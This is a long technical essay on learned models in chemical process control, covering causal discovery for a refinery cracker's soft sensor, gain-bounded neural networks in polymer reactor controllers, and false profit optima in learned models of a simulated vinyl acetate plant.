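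| Also, steam and regenerator temperature affect nothing | GFCI | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |

Part of this improvement is automatic, because the rules come from the same reference graph used to score the result. Seven variables allow 42 arrows, of which six are true, so random guesses would be right 14% of the time. The full set of rules forbids 20 of the 36 false arrows, which raises that rate to 27%, and it fixes the direction of four of the six true ones. The algorithms beat guessing in every row, so the data do contribute something.

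The rules may also be wrong. Hot catalyst from the regenerator supplies the heat for cracking, so the regenerator's temperature affects how much catalyst has to circulate, yet the rules forbid an arrow from that temperature to the circulation rate. They also forbid any arrow into the feeds, because engineers set the feeds. But an engineer who cuts the feed when the regenerator runs hot creates such an arrow, as the distillation column's operators did when they changed the reflux in response to purity.

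In *Discovering Alarm Event Causality Based on Neural Point Process Modeling*, Zhang, Hu and Gopaluni (2025) used a connection matrix derived from plant drawings to trace which alarms set off others after a pump failure in a simulated chemical plant. Without the matrix, the graph of 13 alarms was much denser and included a link between physically disconnected equipment. The method identified the first alarm correctly with or without the matrix. Because the matrix is symmetric, it records connections but not the direction of flow, so it cannot rule out a causal arrow that points upstream.

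Drawing up such constraints by hand is slow, and software that reads the drawings makes mistakes. In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026), the best configuration of an image-reading language model identified 99.7% of the items in one complex plant, but its total accuracy was only 85%. Most of its errors therefore lay outside item identification, which matters because the constraints depend on the connections between items. If the software misses a pipe, the constraints forbid a link that exists in the plant, and more data cannot restore it. *A Knowledge-Informed Pretrained Model for Causal Discovery* (2026) instead treats expert knowledge, such as the order of processing steps, as guidance that the data can outweigh. This protects against wrong rules, but it also reduces the influence of correct ones.

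Time order is another constraint, because an effect cannot come before its cause. In Ziletti's synthetic plants, the PC algorithm, which tests for links without using time order, ranked a true cause first in 25% of plants. PCMCI+, which runs similar tests but accounts for delays, did so in 78%. More than half of PC's wrong selections were measurements that respond to the target. The Burnaby teams still chose algorithms that ignore time, reasoning that hourly data cannot show the order of events that are minutes apart.

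An engineer reviewing the finished graph looks for a physical route behind each arrow and, where there is none, suspects an unmeasured common cause. The engineer also looks for expected links that are missing. At Burnaby, the selected inputs unexpectedly left out the temperature of the riser, the pipe where cracking takes place. Su and colleagues noted that the refinery usually holds this temperature constant. This review is only practical if people can read the graph, and van Zijl (2020) identifies poorly readable causality maps as a major obstacle to their use in industry. A correct arrow can also have the wrong sign. In *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints*, Guo and Dong (2025) show that even when an algorithm is required to include a path from one variable to another, it can still learn that the first suppresses the second when it actually activates it. They therefore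 add constraints on the sign of the total effect.

### Where the assumptions fail on a plant

DirectLiNGAM assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders, which can easily be false in a cracker. For example, a heavier crude may leave more coke and also lead operators to change the catalyst circulation. *Causal Discovery in Chemical Processes* (Daoutidis, 2024) proposes partial ancestral graphs, which can show that two variables share a hidden cause and can leave the end of an arrow undecided. GFCI produces such graphs, but at Burnaby it still reported six false links when it was given no process knowledge. An undecided arrow is less misleading than a wrong one, but it doesn't help someone decide which valve to move.

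*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) instead trains a neural network on artificial systems whose causes are known. In 40% of the training batches, the supposed cause has no effect, and in some of those a hidden variable still creates a strong association. The network then estimates the probability that a link in new data does not reflect a real effect. According to the paper, the network detects patterns that accompanied hidden causes in training, but no pattern in the data can establish whether an effect is identifiable. The network would give Box's two reactors the same estimate because their records are identical.

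The basic methods also assume that no chain of arrows returns to its starting point, but almost every plant has control loops. Cao and colleagues justify the assumption by treating the cracker as settled at equilibrium, but the column's controller distorted the slope between settled states too. A common remedy is to treat each variable at each moment as a separate point in the graph. The temperature at 10:00 affects the valve at 10:01, which affects the temperature at 10:02, so the loop becomes a chain. This works only if the data are sampled often enough to separate the steps. Control loops did little harm to the better methods in Ziletti's benchmark, but Ziletti had removed the controller's valve and the disturbance that the loop counteracts from the candidate variables. The valve can be identified from the plant's diagram anyway, and good control may leave no trace of the disturbance's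 effect. Daoutidis's graphs can represent loops directly, but this makes them substantially more complex.

Finally, a variable has to change before its effects can be seen in the data. Lim and colleagues advise checking that each tag varies by more than its background noise. The riser temperature fails this check, so its absence from the graph is no evidence that it has no effect on coke. An agent adjusting it would be using a model with no information about the result. The 2026 network concentrates on periods when a suspected cause changes sharply, which makes better use of the variation that exists. But in a plant, a sharp change is often an operator's response to a problem, so concentrating on these periods brings back the confounding that the method is meant to avoid.

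Tests on simulated plants show roughly how much these difficulties matter together. KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, had a language model draft a graph of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, from the names and descriptions of 33 variables. The model then revised the draft using partial-correlation tests. The result scored 0.21 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported links that are true with the share of true links found. The best of ten conventional algorithms scored 0.18. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) reports far better results on the same process, with five methods making only a few errors. Most of those five test whether one variable's past helps to predict another, while the ten conventional algorithms ignore time, which may explain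 much of the gap. Whatever the cause, a graph's accuracy can depend heavily on the algorithm and test setup.

### Better predictions and a correct graph

The Burnaby work supports the claim that a few well-chosen inputs predict better than a long list, but it is much weaker evidence that the causal graph is correct. In a later study at the refinery, *Real-Time Tracking of Renewable Carbon Content with AI-aided Approaches*, Cao, Su and colleagues (2024) used three years of data to predict the output of a gasoline ingredient. They chose inputs by training a neural network and ranking each input's contribution to its predictions, without using causal discovery. Cutting 15 inputs to five raised the R² of their preferred regression from 0.52 to 0.83, so selecting inputs can improve predictions even without a causal graph.

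According to the slides, the benefit comes from removing uninformative inputs that make the model less accurate. That probably doesn't explain the 2024 result, because a regression with 15 inputs and some 83,000 training samples can't overfit much. It is more likely that the relationships between some of the discarded inputs and the output changed between the training and test data. This would favour causal selection, since a true cause should keep its effect when operating habits change, but neither study tested that directly.

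A good predictor may also be useless for control. Su and colleagues took their inputs from the graph as a Markov blanket, which consists of a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Steam from the catalyst cooler is probably an effect, because the reference graph of the seven-variable study treats steam production as a result of burning coke. In the 2024 model, a hotter reactor is associated with less of the gasoline ingredient, although one might expect more. The model also uses the conversion rate as an input, and that rate depends on reactor temperature. The temperature coefficient therefore describes a hotter reactor at the same conversion rate, but an operator who raises the temperature also raises conversion.

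For carbon credits, the refinery needs an accurate estimate of one causal quantity, the coke that a barrel of biological feed produces relative to a barrel of fossil feed. A model can have a high R² for total carbon dioxide and still divide the total wrongly between the feeds. The five-input model gave a ratio of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.72), and two carbon-14 assays at a single blend gave 0.61. But the model with all the candidate inputs gave 0.64, so the agreement with the assays is not evidence for the causal selection of inputs.

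The agreement also depends on standardising the variables, which means dividing each by its standard deviation before fitting. Without this step, the same five inputs gave a ratio of 0.90. Standardised coefficients measure the effect of a typical swing in each feed, so unless they are converted back to barrels, their ratio depends partly on how much the refinery varied each feed.

The 2024 model's predictions differed by 1.4 to 6.0% from four carbon-14 results from 2018, two years before its training data began. This is a better test, but the four blends contained only 10.75 to 12.32% biological feed, and every prediction was about 0.62 times the blend's percentage, so the samples in effect tested only that ratio. Samples at 5, 10, 15 and 20% would show whether the ratio holds across the refinery's operating range, for about $2,000 in laboratory fees plus the work of collecting them.

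## Fixing the direction of response in polymer plant controllers

A wrong coefficient in the Burnaby soft sensor would misstate a carbon credit, but in a controller it would move a valve too far or in the wrong direction. Two software companies, Pavilion Technologies and AspenTech, used learned models to control reactors that make polyethylene and polypropylene, but they disagreed about how firmly engineers should fix the models' slopes in advance.

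### Dividing by the gain

Polypropylene makers grade their plastic by melt flow index, a measure of how easily it flows when molten. Hydrogen in the reactor ends the growth of polymer chains early, and shorter chains flow more easily, so more hydrogen raises the index. Suppose the true gain is 0.5 index points per kilogram of hydrogen an hour, the index is 10 and the next order calls for 12. A simple controller divides the required change of 2 points by the gain in its model.

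| Gain in the model | Change in hydrogen (kg/h) | Index after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | +4 | 12 |
| 1.0 | +2 | 11 |
| 0.25 | +8 | 14 |
| 0.05 | +40 | 30 |
| −0.5 | −4 | 8 |

All five models can correctly forecast an index of 10 at the present hydrogen flow, so this forecast does not show which gain is right. With a gain of 1.0, the controller approaches the target slowly, closing half of the remaining gap at each move. With a gain of 0.25, it overshoots to 14, cuts the hydrogen by 8, returns to 10 and keeps swinging between those values. If the model's gain is less than half the true gain, the swings grow. With the wrong sign, the shortfall doubles at each move, as it did in the distillation column. Industrial controllers cap the size and speed of their moves, which limits the damage but does not correct the direction.

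Polymer reactors make many grades of plastic at different settings, so their controllers can't use a single gain for each pair of variables, as a plant that always runs at one setpoint often can. *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, by Piche, Keeler and colleagues, describes a polyethylene reactor that changes grade every few days and makes substandard plastic during each change. Some of its gains vary by a factor of ten or more across the operating range. Neural networks appealed to engineers because they can learn such nonlinear relationships from plant records.

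### Objections from a company with an alternative to sell

*The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (Turner and Guiver, 2003) gives ten reasons why neural networks should never directly control a plant. Turner and Guiver both worked for AspenTech, which sold Aspen Apollo, a controller built on the alternative they proposed. Several of the reasons are about cost or are rhetorical, such as a comparison with a valve that sticks at random, but four concern the slope.

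Ordinary neural networks contain regions where the gain is almost zero. Such a network passes weighted sums of its inputs through a curve, often tanh, which climbs from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The slope of tanh x is 1 at x = 0 but only 0.0013 at x = 4. Where all of a network's units are on the flat ends of their curves, its output barely responds to its inputs, and a controller that divides by the gain calculates an enormous move. More training doesn't remove these regions, because they come from the shape of the curve. Many newer networks use units that are flat on only one side, which makes the problem less severe.

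Turner and Guiver also warned of gain inversion, in which the model's gain has the wrong sign, so the controller closes valves when it should open them. This can be caused by feedback in the records or by a flexible curve that bends to fit noise. With such a curve, the sign may be right at some settings and wrong at others, which a single fitted slope would not show.

Their objection about extrapolation applies even when every variable stays within its usual range. Suppose operators have always raised hydrogen and production rate together. The records form a narrow band, with no examples of high hydrogen at a low rate. When a controller calculates the effect of raising hydrogen at a constant rate, it uses the model outside that band. Checking each variable's range separately would not detect this.

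Finally, the slope of a network may reflect where the training data lie rather than how the process responds. Turner and Guiver trained a network on industrial data until its error on a separate test set was lowest, then plotted its slope. The slope peaked where data were plentiful and dropped towards zero where they were scarce. The network had passed the usual held-out test and its predictions may well have been good, but engineers would have rejected its gains.

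Piche and colleagues, who worked for Pavilion, had evidence that "never" was too strong. Their neural-network controller had been running for two years on a Chevron reactor in Cedar Bayou, Texas, that made 230,000 tons of polyethylene a year. They reported that it halved both the variance of the melt index and the average time for a grade change, and that unscheduled shutdowns stopped.

They built the network from two years of historical records without any step tests, although the distillation column example seems to show that this is inadvisable. Grade changes probably helped, because they fill the records with large setpoint changes unrelated to disturbances.

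Pavilion did not trust the network's slopes either. Its controller calculated the gain at the start and end of each grade change, blended the two during the change, and let engineers set limits on both. According to Piche and colleagues, this control over the gains was important in getting many plants to accept the method. Both companies therefore limited the gain, but they disagreed about whether to do so inside or outside the network.

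### How the bounded derivative network works

Turner and Guiver's network starts from the slope. An ordinary network of tanh units describes how the gain varies, and its integral gives the prediction. Since the integral of tanh z is log(cosh z), the prediction, with the linear terms gathered together, has the form

y = a + Σ cᵢxᵢ + Σ vⱼ log(cosh zⱼ), where zⱼ = bⱼ + Σ wⱼᵢxᵢ

The x's are the inputs, such as hydrogen and catalyst flow, and training sets all the other coefficients. Differentiating with respect to one input gives its gain:

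gain of xᵢ = cᵢ + Σ vⱼwⱼᵢ tanh zⱼ

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, this gain stays between cᵢ − Σ|vⱼwⱼᵢ| and cᵢ + Σ|vⱼwⱼᵢ|. These limits contain only coefficients, so they hold for every input, including combinations that never occurred in the plant. If an engineer knows that hydrogen raises the melt index by at least 0.1 points per unit, they require the lower limit to be at least 0.1. The training software then looks for the best fit among the coefficients that meet this requirement.

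Turner and Guiver illustrate the idea with y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x. Its slope, tanh x + 1.1, always lies between 0.1 and 2.1. The table compares this function with an ordinary tanh unit and gives the move a controller would calculate from the local slope to raise the output by 0.1.

| x | Slope of log(cosh x) + 1.1x | Calculated move | Slope of tanh x | Calculated move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.0013 | 75 |
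| −2 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 75 |

With a minimum slope of 0.1, the calculated move can never exceed 1. Beyond about 3 in either direction, the curve is almost a straight line, so the model extrapolates with a constant gain. This is safer than a gain that fades to zero or changes sign, but the constant may still be wrong. Turner and Guiver concede in the abstract of *Introducing the bounded derivative network* that extrapolation is typically no advantage unless the process is completely understood.

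The limits can also be wider than the gain's actual range, and then training rejects good models. For example, a process that responds weakly at both ends of its range and strongly in the middle could have a gain of 0.1 + tanh(x + 5) − tanh(x − 5). This gain never falls below 0.1, because the two tanh terms cancel far from the centre. The formula for the limits doesn't account for the cancellation and gives a lower limit of −1.9, so a rule requiring a positive lower limit excludes this model.

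AspenTech's documents conflict on how flexible the network is. Turner and Guiver call it a universal approximator, meaning that it can imitate any continuous curve. In their patent, *Computer Method and Apparatus for Constraining a Non-Linear Approximator*, Turner, Guiver and colleagues (2008) describe the invention as "not a universal approximator". The patent's description is correct for the network as plants use it, because training enforces limits that, by design, prevent it from imitating any curve that violates them.

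Another problem on Turner and Guiver's list arises when inputs affect several outputs in nearly the same proportions, as in Patwardhan and Gopaluni's high-purity column. Turner and Guiver point out that hard limits on a neural network's gains don't protect a plant from this. Limits inside the network don't either, because they bound each gain separately. If two inputs each have a gain of 1 on both outputs, all four gains lie between 0.1 and 2.1, yet no combination of moves can raise one output without raising the other. Turner and Guiver's claim of "guaranteed global invertibility" therefore holds for each pair of input and output, but not necessarily for a whole plant.

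### What the plant evidence measures

Turner and Guiver fitted their network to industrial polypropylene data, predicting melt index from hydrogen flow with an R² of 93%. The gain falls smoothly as hydrogen increases and levels off at 0.4, a limit the engineers had imposed. The fit shows that the network could still predict well under the constraint, but it is not evidence that the gains were right, because, as Turner and Guiver themselves argue, good prediction is no guide to the gain. They do not compare the gain curve with a step test or give the R² of an ordinary network on the same data.

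The plant example is a polyethylene unit in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, run by the chemical company SABIC. Turner and Guiver plot simulated grade changes for it. The downward change is about 50% faster than the upward one because a reactor loses reactants faster than it builds them up. The controller handles both with one set of tuning parameters. The evidence from the plant itself is a statement by SABIC's IT manager, who credits the controller with faster transitions, more throughput and less off-specification material. AspenTech's announcement, *Innovative AspenTech Solution Delivers New Levels of Manufacturing Performance to Polymers Industry*, lists similar benefits.

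Turner and Guiver also mention more than 30 applications in polymer production. This is evidence that plants were willing to install the network, but not of how well it worked or how often a gain limit prevented a bad move. Pavilion had reported 50 applications besides the Chevron reactor, in several industries, so the technology that Turner and Guiver rejected would rank higher by number of installations. Chevron's results are more informative because they include plant performance figures. However, they come from a comparison of the reactor before and after the new controller was installed, so the effect of the network can't be separated from that of the rest of the software.

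Engineers at Siemens tested the network independently of AspenTech. Minin and Lang (2009), in *Monotonic Recurrent Bounded Derivative Neural Network*, applied it to data on abalone, share prices, brain signals and ball bearings, and obtained R² values from 0.10 to 0.99. They reported only its predictive accuracy, and none of their data came from a plant under control.

*Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* (2014) describes a later project that made a different use of the network, at a plant that already had a detailed model of its reaction chemistry. Engineers ran that model about 50,000 times across the operating region, trained a bounded derivative network on the results and then tuned it against plant data. Because the engineers chose the inputs for those runs, operators' reactions could not reverse the sign of a gain. The gains were therefore about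 as accurate as the chemistry in the original model. AspenTech still sells its nonlinear controller for polymer plants in 2026.

### Checking the slope at points or everywhere

The older way to control a network's gain is to check it at selected points during training. Hartman published a method of this kind in 2000, and Pavilion built it into its software. In the simplest version, the training software calculates the gain at a sample of points and adds a penalty to the prediction error wherever the gain is too low. This works for any network, but the gain can still change sign between the points. The Chevron reactor has seven inputs, so checking ten levels of each in every combination would take 10 million points. Training may also leave a small violation at a checked point if this improves the fit enough.

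Penalties remain the default method in deep learning, according to *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026). The paper proposes training a second network, whose output can never be negative, alongside the first. The second network supplies a permitted target for the first network's slope at each point, and training brings the actual slope close to that target. Because the match is learned, this method, like penalties, pushes the slope toward positive values but does not prove that it is positive everywhere.

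Networks with a guaranteed direction of response existed before AspenTech's product. Sill's *Monotonic Networks* (1997) described a network that can only produce monotonic functions, which never fall as an input rises, and applied it to corporate bond ratings. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) explains that a simple way to get this property is to replace every weight in a network with its absolute value. If every weight is zero or positive and every unit's curve rises, raising an input can't lower the output. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that networks of this kind can approximate any monotonic function if their units flatten out on alternating sides. However, these networks can still have a slope of zero, so a controller also needs a positive minimum slope like the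 one in the bounded derivative network.

The clearest evidence that a model can predict better yet have worse gains comes from a supercomputer's cooling plant. In *Shape-Preserving Networks*, Suau, Edwards and colleagues (2026) predicted the power used by Marconi100's chillers from about 690,000 measurements of outdoor temperature and computing load. Power should rise with both, and their network guarantees this by integrating a function that is always positive. An ordinary network fitted the test data slightly better, with an R² of 0.879 against 0.875. But in 14% of the slices they took through it, predicted power fell somewhere as temperature rose, and in 21% it fell somewhere as load rose.

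Suau and colleagues attribute the better score to a shutdown on an August afternoon in 2021, when chiller power dropped from about 560 to 305 kilowatts for four hours in hot weather. The ordinary network learned the dip as if it were part of normal operation. An agent relying on that network could set aside too little power for cooling on a hot day. They measured only predictions on this plant and did not let either network control it.

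Toyota's research laboratory and Kyoto University tested constraints on several variables at once, in simulation. In *Modeling and Control of Deep Sign-Definite Dynamics*, Kato, Shima and Kashima (2025) start from a table listing, for each pair of variables, whether one may raise, may lower or must not affect the other. In their system of two water tanks, for example, the pump may raise the level in the first tank but cannot directly affect the second. They trained the same kind of model with and without the table. On a random split of the data, the table made little difference (R² was 0.93 with it and 0.94 without). When they trained both versions on runs with higher water levels and tested them on the runs with the lowest, R² was 0.79 with the table and −0.17 without it, which is worse than always predicting the average.

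For a simulated hybrid car, an ordinary neural network had the best R² on the random split (0.83), but its R² outside the training range was −63. The constrained model scored 0.71 on the random split and 0.52 outside the training range. When the ordinary network controlled the car, the battery charge sometimes appeared to rise while the motor was drawing power. The tank and car results support Turner and Guiver's argument about extrapolation better than their own polypropylene fit does, though a simulated tank has no faulty sensors or unmeasured impurities. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks* (2024) reports that monotonic constraints, built in or imposed by a penalty, also improved models of two real systems, a building's ventilation and a small laboratory heater.

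AspenTech later turned to deep learning, correcting the model's gains outside the network. Its 2022 patent application, *Apparatus and Methods to Build a Reliable Deep Learning Controller*, describes a model trained without constraints. While running, the controller calculates the model's gains at the current operating point and replaces them with the closest set that satisfies the engineer's rules. It then uses the corrected gains to plan a move within a limited distance of that point, for example 10% of each variable's range. If the plan reaches the edge of that region, the controller calculates and corrects the gains again at the new point.

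This lets engineers change a rule without retraining the network. The inventors also say there is no efficient way to impose such rules while training a sophisticated deep model. Kato and colleagues imposed them during training, but on models with at most a few hundred coefficients.

When the network's gain has the wrong sign, the correction only moves it to the nearest permitted value. If the rule requires a gain of at least zero, the corrected gain is zero, as it was for the distillation column's records. If the minimum is 0.1, the corrected gain is 0.1, whatever the true value is. Because the engineer's limit determines the size of the gain in these cases, the engineer needs to choose the limit as carefully as the sign.

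### When the engineer's rule is wrong or too loose

Some gains change sign. Suppose a reactor's yield peaks at 90% at 200 °C and falls to 80% at 180 and 220 °C, because above 200 °C the product starts to break down. An engineer who has only run the reactor below 200 °C may insist that a higher temperature always raises the yield. If the records cover the whole range evenly and follow a parabola, the best-fitting curve that never falls rises to 87.5% at 190 °C and stays there, so the model no longer shows a peak. If the constraint requires even a slight rise everywhere, an agent seeking the highest yield will choose 220 °C, the worst setting above the peak, whereas a model without the constraint would have put the peak at 200 °C.

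The 2022 application exempts variables whose gain truly changes sign, and warns that unnecessary constraints introduce modelling errors. It relies on the engineer to know which variables to exempt. If adding a constraint greatly reduces accuracy, the constraint may be wrong, but a constraint that correctly overrides closed-loop bias will also worsen the fit to the records. Step tests on either side of the suspected peak can show whether the gain really changes sign.

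The sign of a response can sometimes be derived from physics. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a power grid, where simplified network equations show that voltage rises with reactive power. The sign is only as reliable as those simplified equations. Rules may also hold only while the equipment is in normal use. The chillers' power fell during the shutdown, and a model that can't represent this will predict too much power whenever a chiller is off.

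The relative size of gains matters as well. AspenTech gives the example of a condenser with two cooling fans, one twice as powerful as the other. A model can have both signs right but give the weaker fan the stronger effect, and a controller using it may act erratically and make the temperature oscillate. Engineers can rule this out by fixing the ratio of the two gains, if they know it.

Limits on a single gain can allow large errors. Some gains in the Chevron reactor vary by a factor of ten or more, so limits that cover every grade must be at least that far apart. The model can then be wrong by the same factor and still be within those limits. With limits of 0.1 and 2.1, for example, a model may use 0.1 at a setting where the true gain is 2.1, and the simple controller would move the hydrogen 21 times too far. Step tests at each grade would allow narrower limits, but Piche and colleagues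 considered open-loop tests in several operating regions impractical at most plants.

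## A vinyl acetate plant where accurate models chose the wrong operating point

Knowing whether a response rises or falls with a setting helps less when the response is profit, because profit usually rises up to the best setting and falls beyond it, like the yield of the reactor that peaked at 200 °C. Software that searches for the best setting needs a model that puts this peak in the right place. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) used a simulated chemical plant with a known best setting to test whether models that predict the plant closely also locate its peak profit. Models that passed the usual checks often put the peak in the wrong place, and the worst of them led to a setting that earned less than half as much as the best one.

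### How real-time optimisation uses a model

Real-time optimisation software chooses a plant's setpoints to maximise profit. It runs every few hours or days, or when a price changes, and the controllers beneath it hold the plant at the chosen setpoints. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (Del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional two-step scheme. The software adjusts the parameters of a model of the plant to fit the latest measurements, then searches the model for the most profitable setpoints. Once the plant has settled there, the software takes new measurements and repeats both steps.

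This cycle may never reach the best setting if the model has the wrong form. In 1994, control engineers published the condition that at least one choice of parameters must make the model's optimum match the plant's. Suppose the plant's profit peaks at 200 °C, but the model's equations place the peak between 205 and 230 °C whatever parameters the software chooses. New measurements will then move the model's optimum within that range, but never to 200 °C.

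Traditional models are derived from first principles, and building and maintaining them takes highly qualified engineers. Often nobody knows the kinetics, the equations that give the speed of each reaction, well enough to write them down. Learning the kinetics, or even the whole model, from plant data is therefore attractive.

### Three ways to put a mass balance into a learned model

Vinyl acetate is an ingredient of paints and glues. Plants make it from ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen, and each molecule of vinyl acetate uses up one molecule of acetic acid. In the simulated plant, 60% of the acid that fails to react returns to the reactor and the rest leaves as a purge. At the plant's best setting, with all flows steady, the acid balance in moles per second is

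17.15 fed = 13.13 converted to vinyl acetate + 4.02 purged

While conditions are changing, the reactor can also gain or lose acid:

accumulation = inflow − outflow − consumption by the reaction

Suppose a neural network predicts that 13.30 moles a second react and 4.10 leave in the purge. Together, that is 0.25 moles a second more than the feed supplies. *Physics-Constrained Machine Learning for Chemical Engineering* (Mukherjee and Zavala, 2025) groups the ways of dealing with such errors into three families.

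A soft constraint is a penalty like those used on the gains of polymer controllers, here applied to the imbalance. Training minimises

λ₁ × (prediction error)² + λ₂ × (imbalance)²

The engineer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Standard training software can handle this, but some imbalance may remain, and badly chosen weights slow training and make the predictions less accurate.

A hard constraint makes the balance hold exactly. One method moves the network's predictions to the nearest values that satisfy the equation. In the example, it would subtract 0.125 from each figure, giving 13.175 and 3.975. Another method finds the network's weights and solves the physical equations together. It can handle more complicated physics but becomes slow when the network or dataset is large.

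A hybrid model keeps the known balance equations and uses a neural network to learn only the missing part, in this case the reaction rates. The equations convert those rates into concentrations and flows, so the model conserves mass whatever rates the network predicts.

All three approaches can still give a wrong answer that satisfies the material balance. If 12.50 moles react and 4.65 leave in the purge, the total is still 17.15, but the plant makes 5% less product. The balance fixes only the total, and how much of it becomes product depends on the reaction rate.

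### The simulated plant and the six models

Dake and colleagues simulated a reactor followed by simplified separation equipment, with one recycle stream for gas and one for acid. A side reaction burns some of the ethylene to carbon dioxide and water. The optimiser can change the three feed rates, the fraction of gas recycled and the reactor temperature. High feed rates leave the chemicals too little time to react, and low ones make too little product. Recycling more gas improves the yield but uses more energy.

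Because of these trade-offs, profit has a single peak, at 427 K with 57% of the gas recycled. Searches from many starting points found no other peak. At that point, the plant earns $293 a second at notional prices, or 7.4% of its revenue.

To generate training data, Dake and colleagues ran the simulated plant at 200 random combinations of settings, holding each until the plant settled, and kept 30% of the runs for validation. They varied temperature by up to 10% around its best value and the other settings by up to 30%. Operators can rarely make such large test moves on a real plant. The optimiser later searched exactly these ranges, so it never moved a setting outside the range of the data. Because the settings were random, the data contained none of the feedback or confounding that reversed the sign in the distillation column.

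The hybrid models use two small networks, one for each reaction rate, inside the plant's balances. The black-box models use one larger network to learn how all seven concentrations in the reactor change, and take only the total flow out of the reactor from a mass balance. They can therefore create or destroy individual substances inside the reactor. Misener and Biegler, in *Formulating data-driven surrogate models for process optimization*, describe a general pattern in which a learned model of one unit leaves the balances between units intact but may break those inside it.

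Dake and colleagues trained models in six ways, using 20 sets of starting weights for each. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error on the validation runs, as a percentage of the mean concentration.

| Model | Trained on | Starting weights | Sensor noise | Validation error | Finds the plant's optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Reaction rates | Random | None | 0.7% | Yes |
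| Hybrid | Concentrations | From the rate-trained networks | None | 1.5% | Occasionally |
| Hybrid | Concentrations | Random | None | 2.2% | Not reliably |
| Hybrid | Concentrations | Random | 1% | 2.2% | Not reliably |
| Black-box | Concentrations | Random | None | 4.8% | Not reliably |
| Black-box | Concentrations | Random | 1% | 4.8% | Not reliably |

The plotted predictions of all four kinds of hybrid model almost match the measurements, and the 20 versions of each kind are nearly indistinguishable. Engineers often take such agreement as a sign that they can trust a model. The black-box models fit less closely, but their 20 versions also agree with one another.

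The optimiser then searched each model from three starting points, and Dake and colleagues calculated what the plant would actually earn at the recommended settings. The rate-trained networks led to almost no loss from any starting point. In the other five cases, the losses were significant and depended on the starting point. The worst hybrid model cost the plant just over 30% of the profit, and the worst black-box model more than 50%. Both had learned from noisy data, but the models trained on perfect concentration measurements also failed, so noise was not the main cause.

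The models failed because they contained false optima, settings where predicted profit peaks but the plant's actual profit does not. Dake and colleagues chose starting points around the middle of the permitted ranges, where they had placed the true optimum, so the models led the optimiser away from the right answer. Losses of this size could leave a plant worse off than if it had not used the software. A plant already running 5% below its best profit would lose a further 25 percentage points by following a model that loses 30%.

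### Locating the cause

The data were good enough to find a good operating point. Dake and colleagues fitted a model to about 0.25% of them, using the correct form of rate equation with only nine unknown constants. The model's profit loss was below 0.001% without noise, 0.019% with 0.1% noise and 1.28% with 1% noise. At the highest noise level, the fit gave one of the exponents as 1.02 instead of 1.10, but the peak was still close to the right place because the equation had the correct form.

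The networks trained on reaction rates found the optimum, and they had the same structure as the other hybrids, with about 700 weights, so network size was not the problem either. Engineers could not normally train networks this way, because plants measure concentrations, not reaction rates.

Training on concentrations gives much weaker information about the rates. When Dake and colleagues compared the networks' rates with the true ones, the match got worse from case to case even though the concentration plots looked the same. A rate error can be hard to see in concentrations. For example, if a simple stirred reactor converts 80% of its feed and the reaction speed is proportional to concentration, a rate constant that is 10% too high raises the predicted output by less than 2%, because the faster reaction uses up its own feed, which slows it down again.

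The training procedure caused further damage. Dake and colleagues started one set of hybrid models from the rate-trained weights, which already put the optimum in the right place, and continued training them on noise-free concentrations. The networks drifted away from those weights, and afterwards only a few led to a near-zero loss.

For the first half of training they used Adam, a standard algorithm. It adjusts the weights after looking at part of the data, here a fifth, without checking whether the total error has fallen. This helps it escape poor solutions, but it can also make it leave good ones. For the second half they used L-BFGS, which looks at all the data and checks each step, but the weights had already moved and it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Smaller steps in the first half reduced the drift, but only by keeping the networks near an answer that an engineer would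 not have.

The drift also complicates the paper's claim that a good fit is not enough. The networks that drifted had a validation error of 1.5%, twice that of the networks they started from. Training had made both the predictions and the decisions worse, so a better algorithm might have improved both using the same concentrations. However, an engineer who sees an error of 1.5 or 2.2% cannot know that 0.7% was possible. Dake and colleagues argue that longer training would not have helped because the error had levelled off. But Misener and Biegler point out that the weights of a neural network often fail to settle at a minimum even when the training error has stopped changing.

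### How a small prediction error creates a false peak

An example with one variable shows how a close fit can go with the wrong optimum. Let x be the temperature in degrees above the best setting. Suppose a plant has revenue of 4,000 + 10x dollars an hour and costs of 3,700 + 10x + 0.1x², which leaves a profit of 300 − 0.1x². The costs are known, and a model learns the revenue with an error that rises and falls every 20 degrees:

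error = −20 cos(2πx/20)

The error in predicted revenue never exceeds $20, or about 0.5% of revenue, so predicted and actual revenue would be hard to tell apart on a plot, but predicted profit behaves very differently.

| Degrees above the best setting | Actual profit ($/h) | Predicted profit ($/h) | Actual slope ($/h per degree) | Predicted slope ($/h per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 280 | 0 | 0 |
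| 5 | 297.5 | 297.5 | −1 | +5.3 |
| 10 | 290 | 310 | −2 | −2 |
| 15 | 277.5 | 277.5 | −3 | −9.3 |
| 20 | 260 | 240 | −4 | −4 |
| 25 | 237.5 | 237.5 | −5 | +1.3 |
| 30 | 210 | 230 | −6 | −6 |

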